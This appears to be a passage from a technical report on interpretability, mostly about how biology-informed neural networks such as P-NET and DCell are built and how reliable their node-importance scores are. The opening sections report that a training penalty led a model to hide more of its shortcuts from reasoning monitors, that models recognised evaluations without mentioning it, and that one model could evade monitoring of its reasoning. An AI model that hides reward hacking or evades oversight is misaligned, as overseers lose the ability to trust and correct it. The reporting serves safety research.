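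Disagreement between faithfulness measures also has practical effects. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two such measures to pick explanations to include in prompts. The choice of measure changed which explanations they picked and how much these helped.

Even if the measures agreed, they could all be wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes the FaithMATE study, states that the study measures agreement rather than validity.

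Zaman and Srivastava approached validity in an earlier paper, *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025), by editing what a model knows. Suppose an edit makes a model treat two people as both born in Spain, so it answers "yes" when asked whether they come from the same country. An explanation that cites Spain is then faithful and one that cites France is not, although both support the answer. With many such pairs of a faithful text $u_i$ and an unfaithful text $v_i$, the diagnosticity of a measure $F$ is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

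$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[F(u_i) > F(v_i)\big]$$

Random guessing would score about 0.5. As with the other planted answers, the method depends on the edit working as intended. Filler without repetition gives more reliable measurements, so Zaman and Srivastava later replaced the whole reasoning with a single "...".

### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

Training can change how much a model's written reasoning reveals, so all these results apply to a model as it was trained. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

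*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes more details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The 61% is the relative fall in hacking-related terms, while features typical of shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. If those features track the number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became 126 by the end. The number that the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted hacking terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was taking fewer shortcuts.

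In a comparable run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This supports Google's view that the penalty caused the fall in mentions, although the affected run was small and not part of any production model. Zvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's stated policy of avoiding training directly against the monitors that read its models' reasoning. Zvi adds that indirect pressure may still make the reasoning harder to monitor.

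Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic made the same mistake as Google, and warns that such incidents can hide misbehaviour or make deliberate misbehaviour look accidental. Later models may inherit the problem if developers train them on the affected texts. Anyone who relies on written reasoning as evidence should therefore ask whether training ever rewarded or penalised its content.

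### Useful evidence despite the gaps

Recent models' written reasoning still leaves out information that their activations contain. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, Anthropic used a method that translates activations into plain text to look for signs that the model recognised it was being tested. The Decoder reports that these signs appeared more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, but in most of them the written reasoning almost never mentioned a test. As with a probe, finding the information doesn't show that it affected the model's behaviour, and the translations need testing too.

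Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng says Gemini models do this better than OpenAI's. According to Zvi, Gemini 4 Argon's reasoning is readable by default, and the model can often evade monitoring of it when it has an incentive to, but it then does worse on hard tasks. This fits the earlier finding that how much a model depends on its written reasoning varies with the task. A model can leave out a step without doing worse only if it doesn't need to write that step down, so written reasoning is probably most informative on tasks the model can't solve without it.

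Google DeepMind's safety team believes its work helped move the field from dismissing chains of thought as unfaithful to treating them as "a very useful tool that is worth preserving" (Google DeepMind, *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, 2026). Google's accidental experiment supports both this view and the warning. At the end of the run, the model still mentioned about 64% of its shortcuts, so a monitor that read the text carefully could have caught most of them. It would have missed the other 36%, which is a good reason to check a model's actions as well as its reasoning, as Google does.

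## How biology-informed networks are built and read

In biology-informed networks, researchers take the hidden nodes' names and connections from a database, whereas the hidden nodes in the networks discussed so far had no names until researchers tried to find some.

### Genes and pathways

A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most genes in these databases hold the instructions for making a protein. Proteins work in groups. When DNA breaks, for example, some proteins detect the break, some stop the cell from dividing, and others repair the DNA. Biologists have spent decades recording which genes belong to which of these groups, called pathways.

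Three public databases supply many of the connections in these networks. Reactome describes biochemical reactions and arranges pathways in a hierarchy, from narrow ones up to broad processes such as the cell cycle. KEGG, the Kyoto Encyclopedia of Genes and Genomes, presents pathways as maps and is often used for metabolism. The Gene Ontology is a vocabulary for the parts and processes of a cell, with each term placed under one or more broader terms.

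Selby and colleagues reviewed these networks and found that designers used Reactome and KEGG equally often, and the Gene Ontology next most often. The databases differ in the genes they cover and in how much their pathways overlap, but few researchers have studied how the choice of database affects a network. Designers also tend to keep only the list of genes in each pathway, which leaves out whether a gene switches the pathway on or off.

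### From a database to a mask

A designer turns such a list into a network in five steps:

1. List the genes in the data and the pathways that contain them.
2. Make a table $M$, called a mask, with a row for each pathway and a column for each gene. Enter 1 if the database places the gene in the pathway, and 0 if it doesn't.
3. Multiply each weight by its entry in the mask before calculating the layer.
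4. Add further layers in the same way, with masks that connect narrow pathways to the broader ones above them.
5. Connect the broadest processes to the output, and train the weights to predict the outcome.

For gene values $x$, weights $W$ and constants $b$, the activations of the pathway layer are

$$h = \sigma\big((M \circ W)\,x + b\big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two tables entry by entry and $\sigma$ is the fixed function at each node. Suppose pathway A contains genes 1 and 2, and pathway B contains genes 2 and 3. With some example weights,

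$$M = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1 & 1\end{pmatrix},\quad W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & 0.7\\ 0.9 & 0.4 & 0.3\end{pmatrix},\quad M \circ W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.5 & 0\\ 0 & 0.4 & 0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The mask removes the weight from gene 3 to pathway A and the weight from gene 1 to pathway B. For a patient with gene values (1, 1, 2) and $b = 0$, the weighted sums are 0.5 for A and 1.0 for B. If $\sigma$ is the hyperbolic tangent, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, the activations are 0.46 and 0.76. Lowering gene 3 to 0 leaves A at 0.46 and reduces B to 0.38.

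The mask guarantees that node A never receives anything from gene 3, but not that its activation measures how active pathway A is in the patient. Training compares only the network's predictions with the outcomes, and nobody supplies a measured pathway activity for the node to match. Suppose the output is

$$s = 1.2A + B$$

Reversing the signs of all the weights into A changes its activation from 0.46 to −0.46. If the weight out of A also changes from 1.2 to −1.2, the output stays the same for every patient. Training therefore does not favor a network in which a high value of A means an active pathway. Overlapping pathways create a similar ambiguity. If gene 2 belongs to both A and B and is the only gene that affects the outcome, the network can pass its effect through A, B or both with equal accuracy.

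Real hierarchies also have branches of unequal length, which designers must fit into a fixed number of layers. Some designers pad the short branches with dummy nodes. Each dummy node applies $\sigma$ again, so two of them with weights of 1 reduce an activation of 0.76 to 0.57. Other designers let connections skip layers, which avoids this distortion but takes more programming.

Many designers also add nodes with no biological name. Of the 70 models that Selby and colleagues classified by architecture, 35 had fully connected hidden layers alongside the named ones. These layers may capture interactions missing from the database, but they make the network harder to interpret.

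### DCell

*Using deep learning to model the hierarchical structure and function* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced DCell, a model of a yeast cell with 2,526 components, or subsystems, from the Gene Ontology. The input is the set of deleted genes, usually two, and the output is how well the yeast grows. The Ideker Lab, which developed DCell, says it trained the network on about 12 million measurements. Each subsystem has several nodes, which receive input only from the subsystems directly below it.

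*Making deep learning models transparent* (Chen and Lu, 2018), a commentary on DCell, explains that the researchers used a score called relative local improvement in predictive power (RLIPP) to find the subsystems that matter. The score measures how much better a subsystem's activations predict the outcome than those of the subsystems below it do. *Hierarchical Models of Biological Systems*, a thesis that calls the model DeepCell, reports that 484 subsystems, about a fifth of the total, account for 80% of the importance for predicting growth.

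A later network for predicting drug responses, described in *Prediction of anticancer drug sensitivity using an interpretable model*, calculates the score as

$$\text{RLIPP} = \frac{P_2 - P_1}{P_1}$$

Here $P_2$ is the correlation between the true outcomes and predictions made from the parent's activations, and $P_1$ is the average of that correlation across its children. Suppose two children have correlations of 0.6 and 0.2, so $P_1$ is 0.4. A parent that only copies the better child has a correlation of 0.6 and a score of 0.5, even though it adds nothing. Like any probe, the score also doesn't measure whether the rest of the network uses the information it detects.

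### Knowledge-primed networks

In *Knowledge-primed neural networks enable biologically interpretable deep learning on single-cell sequencing data*, Fortelny and Bock (2020) named each hidden node after a single protein, protein family or protein complex instead of a pathway. Their first network predicts whether a cell has been stimulated through its T cell receptor, a protein complex that immune cells use to detect foreign material. They trained it on gene activity in 1,735 individual cells.

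In a cell, the signal travels from the receptor through signalling proteins to transcription factors, which switch genes on or off. The network runs in the opposite direction, from genes through transcription factors and signalling proteins to the receptor, because gene activity is what researchers can measure. Fortelny and Bock took the signalling connections from the SIGNOR database and the targets of transcription factors from several other databases.

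The network includes only the shortest paths between the receptor and each transcription factor, and it can't contain loops. Cells use feedback loops, so a network may omit part of the mechanism even if it copies every connection from a database correctly.

To calculate a node's importance, they raise its activation $a$ by $\varepsilon = 0.001$, then lower it by the same amount, and compare the outputs:

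$$\text{node weight} = \left|\frac{f(a + \varepsilon) - f(a - \varepsilon)}{2\varepsilon}\right|$$

In the three-gene example, the output changes by 0.0024 between the two settings of A, so A has a node weight of 0.0024/0.002 = 1.2. The score is the size of the gradient at the node, without its sign, because the sign can differ between copies of the network trained on the same data, as with node A. A gradient-based score also misses a node whose effect has levelled off.

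### P-NET

P-NET predicts whether a prostate cancer is a primary tumour or has become metastatic and resistant to treatment. Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues trained and tested it on 1,013 patients, 333 of whom had resistant disease (*Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, 2021). Each gene node has three inputs, which record mutations, extra copies and deletions of that gene.

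*Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* (Esser-Skala and Fortelny, 2023) reports that the network has 9,229 genes and 3,073 Reactome pathways over 6 layers, though the original paper gives 3,007 pathways. The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, whereas a fully connected network with the same nodes would have more than 270 million.

P-NET also makes a separate prediction after every hidden layer and averages them. A gene can therefore affect the final prediction through the gene layer's own prediction, bypassing the pathways, so tracing its influence only through the pathways gives an incomplete account.

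For node importance, Elmarakeby and colleagues apply DeepLIFT to each layer. They add up a node's scores over all the patients in the test set and then drop the sign:

$$C_i = \Big|\sum_{p} C_{i,p}\Big|$$

Because the absolute value is taken after the scores are summed, positive and negative scores cancel. A node that adds 0.4 to the output for each of 50 metastatic cancers and subtracts 0.4 for each of 50 primary ones would get an importance of 0, even though it separates the two groups perfectly. Summing the absolute values instead would give 40.

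Nodes with many connections tend to get high scores. To correct for this, Elmarakeby and colleagues also divide a node's score by its number of connections, but only if that number is more than five standard deviations above the mean. If the limit were 50 connections, a score of 100 would stay the same for a node with 50 connections but drop to about 2 for a node with 51. Esser-Skala and Fortelny found that the corrected scores still favour well-connected nodes and that some of the scores change when the network is retrained.

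### Named nodes still need a post-hoc method

P-NET's architecture supplies only the names of the nodes and the permitted connections between them. DeepLIFT, a post-hoc method that works equally well on networks without named nodes, ranks the nodes. *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer* accordingly describes P-NET as combining built-in and post-hoc interpretation, although Elmarakeby and colleagues describe it as fully interpretable.

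The same is true of the other designs, since RLIPP relies on a probe and knowledge-primed networks use a gradient. *MOViDA*, a later network for predicting drug responses, silences each subsystem in turn, a form of ablation. In *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework*, Glettig, Zhou and colleagues (2026) rebuilt P-NET and replaced DeepLIFT with Integrated Gradients.

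The choice of method can change which pathway ranks first. In the three-gene example, the node weight is 1.2 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks first. DeepLIFT with a reference input of all zeros multiplies these weights by the activations and gives 0.55 for A and 0.76 for B, so B ranks first. Both results are correct, because the weight measures the effect of a small change in the node and the DeepLIFT score measures the node's contribution to this patient's output.

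A pathway ranking therefore needs the same ablation tests as any other claim about internal parts. In P-NET, these tests should also cover each layer's separate predictions, since information can bypass the ablated node.

### What designers claim for these networks

One claim is that the wiring helps when data are scarce, because the network has fewer weights to learn. Elmarakeby and colleagues compared P-NET with a fully connected network that had the same number of weights, training each on 100 to 811 patients. P-NET performed better on average at every training-set size, and the difference was statistically significant up to 500 patients. However, each significance test compared only five cross-validation runs and treated them as independent, although the runs share much of their training data.

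Other methods also do well on this task. Glettig and colleagues reported a median area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91 for their version of P-NET, and all the models they compared, including two traditional methods, exceeded 0.85. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random metastatic case above a random primary one. Comparing P-NET with fully connected networks also can't show whether it benefits from the biology or only from having few connections. That requires a comparison with randomly wired networks.

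Knowledge-primed networks were about as accurate as fully connected networks but had far fewer connections. The network for the T cell receptor had a median AUC of 0.984, while fully connected networks with the same number of nodes ranged from 0.948 to 0.985, depending on their number of layers. The best fully connected network had 151 times as many connections as the knowledge-primed one.

Designers also claim that people can interpret what happens inside these networks. In a UC San Diego news release, DCell's lead researcher, Trey Ideker, says he is most excited that the model is "not a black box". Chen and Lu cite cases in which DCell's account of a gene deletion agreed with independent experiments. However, the top-ranked pathways can include unexpected ones. When Glettig and colleagues trained their network to detect mutations in the gene TP53, two of the top three pathways in the first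 pathway layer concerned DNA damage and cell death, which fits the gene's known role. The third was the trafficking of AMPA receptors, which are best known for carrying signals between nerve cells.

The most ambitious claim for biology-informed networks is that they can lead to discoveries. P-NET ranked the gene MDM4 highly, and Elmarakeby and colleagues then found in the laboratory that disabling it reduced the viability of four prostate cancer cell lines by about 50–80%. In an earlier screen of 17,255 genetic sequences, extra MDM4 had also made cells more resistant to a prostate cancer drug.

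These experiments are good evidence that MDM4 matters in prostate cancer, but weak evidence that P-NET's pathway nodes represent the pathways they are named after. The MDM4 node is in the gene layer and connects directly to measurements of that gene. A simple statistical test on the same patients also found that strong MDM4 amplification was more common in resistant tumours, so researchers could have identified the gene without a neural network. P-NET's contribution was to pick MDM4 out from thousands of genes and link it to pathways around TP53.

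Fortelny and Bock go further and claim to identify important proteins whose activity they never measured. Their network highlighted known regulators of the T cell receptor that four other machine-learning methods missed, a result they call "expected and reassuring". The difference is expected because the other methods score only the activity of genes, and a protein can become active without any change in its gene's activity. But the methods would differ in this way even if the network had picked the wrong proteins. Finding known regulators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Fortelny and Bock built the network from paths that start at the receptor.

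### Few comparisons and many names

It is hard to judge which designs work best because few papers compare biology-informed networks with each other. Of the 86 papers that Selby and colleagues reviewed, 56 compared their network with traditional models and 54 with neural networks that had no biological wiring, but only 22 compared it with another biology-informed network. Selby and colleagues also found no study that conclusively showed that activations reflect both the data and the biological wiring.

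Inconsistent terms make papers on biology-informed networks hard to find. Designers call their networks visible, knowledge-primed, knowledge-guided or ontology-based, and some give them no general name. Selby and colleagues point out that the DCell paper, one of the first to use the term "visible neural network", contains neither "biologically informed" nor "pathway". They had to supplement their database search with papers from earlier reviews and others they already knew. Their own classification of DCell is also inconsistent, since the text presents it as a deep hierarchy but a table lists it as shallow.

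"Biologically-informed neural network" has a second meaning. Lagergren and colleagues use it for networks trained to fit measurements while satisfying a differential equation, such as one describing how a cell population spreads and grows. The training objective encodes the biological knowledge by penalising violations of the equation. The hidden nodes aren't named after genes or pathways, so there are no such names to believe or doubt.

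## Retrain and use control data to see which node scores come from the data

A pathway node in a biology-informed network may get a high importance score because the data support it, because of the random weights that training started from, or because the database gives it a central place in the wiring. Fortelny and Bock developed a procedure to separate these causes in their knowledge-primed networks, and Esser-Skala and Fortelny extended it to P-NET, the prostate cancer network.

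### Replicates and controls, step by step

1. Train replicate networks, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights. Leave out any that don't reach a stated accuracy.
2. Score every node in every replicate, and record the average and spread of each node's scores.
3. Train the same number of networks on control inputs, artificial data in which every gene predicts the label equally well. Consistent differences between node scores then come from the wiring.
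4. Train the same number again on the real inputs with shuffled labels, drawing a new shuffle each time.
5. Put the real and control scores on a common scale, average each node's scores over the replicates, and subtract the control average from the real one. The result is the node's differential score.

Unlike copies with random weights, the control networks go through full training, so they also show how training itself favours well-placed nodes.

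### Why replicate networks disagree

Fortelny and Bock first simulated 2,000 cells, half with a normal profile and half with twofold changes in selected genes, so they knew which genes mattered. In one small network, either of two hidden nodes could supply the information needed for the prediction. Across repeated trainings, the scores of these redundant nodes had a correlation of −0.79, so when one node scored high, the other tended to score low.

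Suppose nodes $A$ and $B$ both equal $x$, and the network should output $x$. Its output is $w_A A + w_B B$, which is correct whenever the weights sum to 1. One replicate might learn weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and another 0.2 and 0.8. As with the two equal genes in the first section, each set of scores is faithful to its own network.

Fortelny and Bock reduced the disagreement with dropout, which sets randomly chosen nodes to zero at each training step. If each node stays on with probability $q$, and the usual scaling by $1/q$ keeps the average output the same, the expected squared error is

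$$x^2\left[(1 - w_A - w_B)^2 + \frac{1-q}{q}\,(w_A^2 + w_B^2)\right]$$

The simulations used a dropout rate of 30%, so $q = 0.7$. For $x = 1$, putting all the weight on $A$ gives an error of 0.43, while splitting it equally gives 0.21, so training favours the equal split. In the simulations, the correlation between the redundant nodes rose to 0.99, meaning the remaining differences between replicates affected both nodes together.

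Three hidden nodes each received several predictive genes, and three others each received only one. Ordinary training gave the two groups similar scores, although the first group had more information. With dropout, which randomly removed input genes during training, the nodes with several predictive genes scored clearly higher.

Fortelny and Bock then trained their T cell receptor network 90 times at each dropout rate from 0 to 50%. They never switched off nodes with a single parent, because the network has so few connections that training otherwise failed. At 10% dropout, the median correlation between the node scores of two replicates rose from 0.737 to 0.912. The median AUC hardly changed, falling from 0.984 to 0.982.

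The 10% rate also gave the strongest enrichment for genes already known to act in T cell receptor signalling, which they took as further support for it. This is an argument from plausibility, since it favours the setting whose results best match what is already known.

Dropout also changes the model being explained. If a hospital uses a network that relies on $A$ alone, scores from networks trained with dropout will wrongly give $B$ half the credit. An analyst who adds dropout to stabilise an explanation should therefore also use the dropout-trained network for predictions. The equal split isn't evidence that cells use both $A$ and $B$, because $B$ would get half the credit even if cells used only $A$.

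### P-NET and DTox after retraining

Elmarakeby and colleagues published P-NET's node rankings from a network trained with fixed random seeds. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET 50 more times with other seeds, and all the replicates predicted about as well as the original. Many nodes kept similar scores, but a significant number did not. In layers 5 and 6, the most important node in the published network ranked second in the replicates. There is no reason to prefer the published ranking, because there is no reason to prefer one seed to another.

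Node scores were much less stable in DTox, a biology-informed network that predicts whether a chemical compound is toxic from the proteins it is likely to bind. Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained it with 51 random seeds and compared the node scores for 97 compounds that had been active in a test of toxicity to mitochondria. Correlations between pairs of networks ranged from −0.98 to 0.98. At the lower extreme, the nodes that scored highest in one network scored lowest in the other. These are the extremes among 1,275 pairs, so they don't show how much a typical pair disagreed, but someone who trained only one network could not have known whether another would give similar scores.

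### Scores that come from the wiring

Retraining can't reveal an error that every replicate shares. Fortelny and Bock demonstrated this with another simulated network, in which node A was connected to two lower nodes and node B to eight. When every gene was equally informative, B still scored higher than A, and both scored higher than the ten nodes below them. Fortelny and Bock then made only some genes informative, including genes below both of A's lower nodes but below few of B's. The raw scores reflected both the data and the wiring. Subtracting the control scores separated these effects and showed that the data supported A more than B.

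For P-NET, Esser-Skala and Fortelny made the control inputs perfectly predictive. They gave every patient with metastatic cancer a mutation and extra copies of every gene, and gave the other patients neither. The networks reached an AUC close to 1. Because every gene had identical data, only the wiring can explain why some nodes consistently scored much higher than others across the 51 replicates.

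They also trained P-NET on shuffled labels, which reduced its AUC on test patients to about 0.5. These networks had learned nothing useful about cancer, but their node scores were again consistent across replicates and about as large as the scores from real labels. A stable score is therefore not evidence that a node matters to the disease. Some of this consistency might come from replicates sharing one shuffle and fitting the same accidental patterns. The methods section leaves out whether each replicate had its own shuffle.

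Well-placed nodes score higher mainly because of their reachability, the number of nodes that have a path leading to them. In a neural network, this indicates how much information a node can receive. P-NET's scores correlated strongly with reachability on both real and shuffled labels. They also correlated strongly with betweenness, which counts the shortest paths that pass through a node, and less strongly with degree, the number of direct connections.

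This explains why P-NET's built-in correction for degree fails. A node can have few direct connections and still receive a lot of information. Suppose one pathway node receives input from two narrower pathways with 100 different genes each, and another receives input directly from 20 genes. A correction based on direct connections would adjust the second node more, because it has 20 connections and the first has only two, even though the first draws on 200 genes.

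### A worked differential score

The raw scores of two sets of networks can differ in overall size, so both studies used quantile normalisation before comparing them. This method sorts the scores in each network, averages the scores that share a rank, and gives every node the average for its rank. Let $\tilde c_i^{(r)}$ be the normalised score of node $i$ in replicate $r$ on real data, and $\tilde k_i^{(r)}$ its normalised score in control replicate $r$. With $R$ replicates of each, the differential score is

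$$D_i = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\tilde c_i^{(r)} - \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\tilde k_i^{(r)}$$

The numbers in the table are invented. To keep the arithmetic short, they are averages over replicates, normalised afterwards.

| Pathway | Real labels | Shuffled labels | Real, normalised | Shuffled, normalised | Differential score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNA repair | 10 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 |
| Cell cycle | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 8 | −2.5 |
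| Immune response | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 | −2.5 |
| Lipid metabolism | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The highest scores are 10 on real labels and 6 on shuffled labels, so the top-ranked node in each column gets their mean, 8. DNA repair ranks first on real labels and gets 8, but it ranks third on shuffled labels and gets 3. Its differential score is 8 − 3 = 5, so its high score depends on the real labels.

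A negative differential score means that a node ranks lower with real labels than with shuffled ones, not that the network ignores it. The cell cycle pathway, for example, has a higher raw score on real labels than on shuffled ones (8 against 6) but a lower rank, so its differential score is −2.5. Normalisation gives both columns the same set of values, so the differential scores always sum to zero. If some nodes have positive scores, others must have negative ones, even if the data support all of them.

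### The androgen receptor, TP53 and four cancers

Esser-Skala and Fortelny calculated differential scores for P-NET, using shuffled labels as the control. The gene for the androgen receptor (AR), through which male hormones drive prostate cancer, scored far above its control. MDM4, which Elmarakeby and colleagues had tested in the laboratory, also scored above its control. TP53 scored below its control, although it had been among the top genes in the original ranking. Esser-Skala and Fortelny conclude that TP53's importance came from network bias, and note that the gene has many functions and is known to distort other analyses of biological networks.

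The result for AR is convincing, because the receptor's role in this cancer is well established and specific. The explanation for TP53 is less certain. Shuffling the labels leaves each patient's gene data unchanged, and a network has more opportunities to fit random labels with a gene that is altered in many patients than with a rarely altered one. TP53 is one of the most frequently mutated genes in cancer, so its high control score may come partly from the data. Checking its score on the artificial control inputs would help, because every gene has the same data there. A high score on those inputs would suggest that the wiring is responsible, while a low score would suggest that the frequency of mutations is.

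In either case, the negative score is not evidence that TP53 is unimportant in prostate cancer. Elmarakeby and colleagues list the gene among the known drivers of metastatic disease. To find out whether P-NET relies on TP53, an analyst would have to change the gene's inputs to the trained network and measure how the output changes.

In a broader test, Esser-Skala and Fortelny trained P-NET to predict metastasis in lung, breast, colorectal and prostate cancer, with 717 to 1,668 patients for each. The raw node scores correlated at 0.55 to 0.83 between cancers, which suggests that much of each ranking came from something other than the particular cancer. After the correction, the correlations fell to between −0.02 and 0.47.

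This drop in the correlations is expected if the correction removes a shared bias, but a correction that merely added noise would also cause it. Averaging over 51 networks removes most of the noise from training, but not the noise from the limited sample of patients. A stronger test would split the patients with one cancer into two halves and check whether the two halves' differential scores agree more closely than the scores for different cancers do.

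### Which control to use

The two controls answer different questions, as the table shows for P-NET.

| | Perfectly predictive inputs | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gene data | Artificial and the same for every gene | Real |
| Accuracy on test patients | Almost perfect | No better than chance |
| What can raise a node's score | Its place in the wiring | Its place in the wiring, and probably how often its genes are altered |
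| Correlation with scores on real data and labels | 0.25 | 0.48 |

Perfectly predictive inputs isolate the effect of the wiring, but they make the task far easier than the real one. Shuffled labels keep the real relationships between genes but leave the network only chance patterns to learn. For the T cell network, Fortelny and Bock used a compromise in which all genes were equally informative but none predicted the class perfectly. They raised or lowered every gene's average activity twofold between the two classes, then drew values at random to imitate the noise of real sequencing.

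Using both controls takes only computing time. A node that scores above both deserves more confidence than one that scores above only the control the analyst chose. If the two controls give different results, the difference can suggest a cause, as with TP53.

### How many replicates, and how to report them

The number of replicates needed depends on how small a difference the analyst wants to detect. Suppose two nodes have average scores of 5 and 4, each with a standard deviation of 2 between replicates, and their scores vary independently. With $R$ replicates, the standard error of the difference is $2\sqrt{2/R}$. With 10 replicates this is 0.89, nearly as large as the difference of 1, and with 50 it is 0.40. Ten replicates may therefore be enough to identify a node that scores far above the rest, but not to rank nodes with similar scores.

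Limited computing power is rarely a good reason to train only one network of this size. Esser-Skala and Fortelny ran their P-NET experiments, including 153 training runs for the original data and the two controls, on an ordinary business laptop.

More replicates also make tiny differences statistically significant. For the T cell network, Fortelny and Bock kept 42 accurate networks per group, compared each node's real and control scores with a t-test, and corrected for the number of nodes. If the averages differ by only a tenth of a standard deviation, 42 networks per group give a p-value of about 0.65, while 1,000 per group give about 0.03. The extra networks add no information about other cells or patients, so papers should report the size of the differential score next to its p-value.

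Averages can also hide differences between replicates. If half of the replicates rely entirely on node $A$ and half on node $B$, both nodes have an average score of 0.5, even though no replicate relies on both. A plot of the individual scores would show two clusters for each node, and the negative correlation between the two nodes' scores would indicate that the nodes can replace each other.

A node's average score across replicates suits a claim about what this architecture tends to learn from these data. For a claim about one network in use, the analyst should report that network's own scores and show where they fall among the replicates. Alternatively, the analyst can combine the replicates' predictions, so that the average score describes the networks in use.

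Retraining with different seeds reveals only one source of disagreement between node scores. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* separates variation in SHAP rankings caused by random starting weights and dropout from variation caused by deliberate choices such as layer size. Scores also depend on which patients are used for training, and replicates trained on the same patients can't reveal that effect.

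In *Phenotype prediction using biologically interpretable neural networks on multi-cohort multi-omics data* (2024), van Hilten, van Rooij and colleagues varied both the random seed and the people in the training data. They used blood samples from 2,940 people in four Dutch cohorts to predict smoking, age and cholesterol. They held out each cohort in turn as the test set and trained ten networks with different seeds each time. For smoking, the gene GPR15 ranked first or second whichever cohort they held out, while another known smoking gene, AHRR, was important in three of the four cases.

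The source of GPR15's importance was less stable than its rank, and an average ranking alone would not show this. On average, 79.8% of its weight came from gene activity and the rest from DNA methylation, a chemical marking of DNA, but the standard deviation was 33.3 percentage points.

### Practice since 2023

Esser-Skala and Fortelny reviewed 25 biology-informed models and found replicate training for only one, an earlier version of van Hilten and colleagues' work. Only the DTox paper had compared its interpretations with those from networks trained on shuffled labels. DTox's wide range of correlations shows that this comparison can't replace replicate training.

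Researchers now know about the problem, but they have no standard test for it. In their 2025 review, Selby and colleagues describe instability from small samples, different data splits and different starting weights. The common remedies they list change the training, for example by adding dropout or forcing weights to be positive. Positive weights determine whether a high activation raises or lowers the next node's value, but not how scores are divided among redundant nodes.

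Two papers from 2026 retrain their networks but describe no control runs for the node scores. Glettig and colleagues measured how much the 20 top-ranked genes overlapped between runs of their new version of P-NET. The overlap was far lower than for traditional methods (random forests and support vector machines). They also divided each pathway's average importance by its standard deviation, and they treat consistently high scores as a sign that the connections represent relevant biology.

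The shuffled-label results undermine that inference, because P-NET's scores were also consistent when it had nothing to learn. By this measure, AMPA receptor trafficking, the unexpected pathway in the TP53 results, had an average score 2.66 times its standard deviation and a p-value below 0.0001. That p-value compares the pathway with others in the same layer, so it can't rule out that the pathway scores highly because of the network's wiring. Running the same analysis on shuffled labels would show whether the pathway still ranks near the top.

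In *HINN prioritizes multi-omics biomarkers associated with cognitive decline*, Vashishath, Beaver and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict scores on four cognitive tests from the blood data of 452 people. They averaged DeepLIFT scores over repeated runs and favoured features that ranked in the top 25 of their data type for at least three of the four tests. Favouring these features doesn't remove wiring bias, because a well-placed feature can rank highly in every network with the same wiring, as happened with the uncorrected scores for the four cancers.

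They did make one check that doesn't depend on the wiring, by correlating the top features directly with the cognitive scores. A measurement of the gene SOCS4 correlated significantly with scores on three of the tests. Several other features that ranked highly on at least three tests had no significant correlation with any cognitive score. These features may matter only in combination with others, or they may rank highly because of the wiring. Training networks on control data would help to distinguish the two explanations.

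### What the correction can't recover

Subtracting a control score can hide important nodes as well as remove spurious ones. In the T cell network, the protein ZAP70 sits next to the output, and most of the information has to pass through it. It therefore received the highest possible weight on both real data and control inputs, so it did not appear among the significant nodes. This is a false negative, because ZAP70 is essential for T cell receptor signalling. The comparison can't show whether the data support a node in such a position.

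A node with a misleading name can also have a stable, positive differential score. Suppose a node called "DNA repair" receives input from 30 genes, but the network uses only one of them, which affects the disease through its separate role in cell death. The node might score high in every replicate and low in every control. These scores would correctly show that the node matters to the prediction and that its importance depends on the real data. But the calculation doesn't use the node's name, so the scores would be the same if the designer had called it "lipid metabolism".

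## Randomise the wiring to see whether biological knowledge matters

The links in a biology-informed network, unlike its node names, affect its calculations. To test whether the biological knowledge in these links matters, researchers replace them with random ones, train both networks and compare the results. If the knowledge matters, the network with random links should predict less accurately or pick out different genes.

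### The procedure, and what each kind of randomisation keeps

1. Make a random mask with the same number of links as the database's mask.
2. Train both versions on the same patients, and repeat this with many random seeds and many splits into training and test patients.
3. Repeat with other random masks, because a single one may be unusually good or bad.
4. Compare accuracy on the test patients, pairing runs that used the same split.
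5. Rank the genes in both versions. Compare the agreement between the versions with the agreement between replicates that share the same wiring.

The type of random mask determines what the test can detect. Suppose pathway A contains genes 1 and 2, B contains genes 1 and 3, and C contains genes 1 and 4. Gene 1 is a hub because it belongs to every pathway. The table gives an example of each type of mask.

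| What the mask keeps | A | B | C | Pathways with gene 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (the database) | 1, 2 | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 3 |
| Total number of links | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Also the number of genes per pathway | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 1, 2 | 1 |
| Also the number of pathways per gene | 1, 3 | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 3 |

To make the strictest type, the analyst picks two links, such as A–2 and B–3, and swaps their genes to get A–3 and B–2. The analyst repeats this many times and skips any swap that would duplicate a link.

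If the database version beats the loosest random version but not the strictest, its advantage comes from how many links each node has. Gene 1 could have many links because it takes part in many processes, which would still reflect biology, or because biologists have studied it more than other genes.

### Fifteen published models with random links

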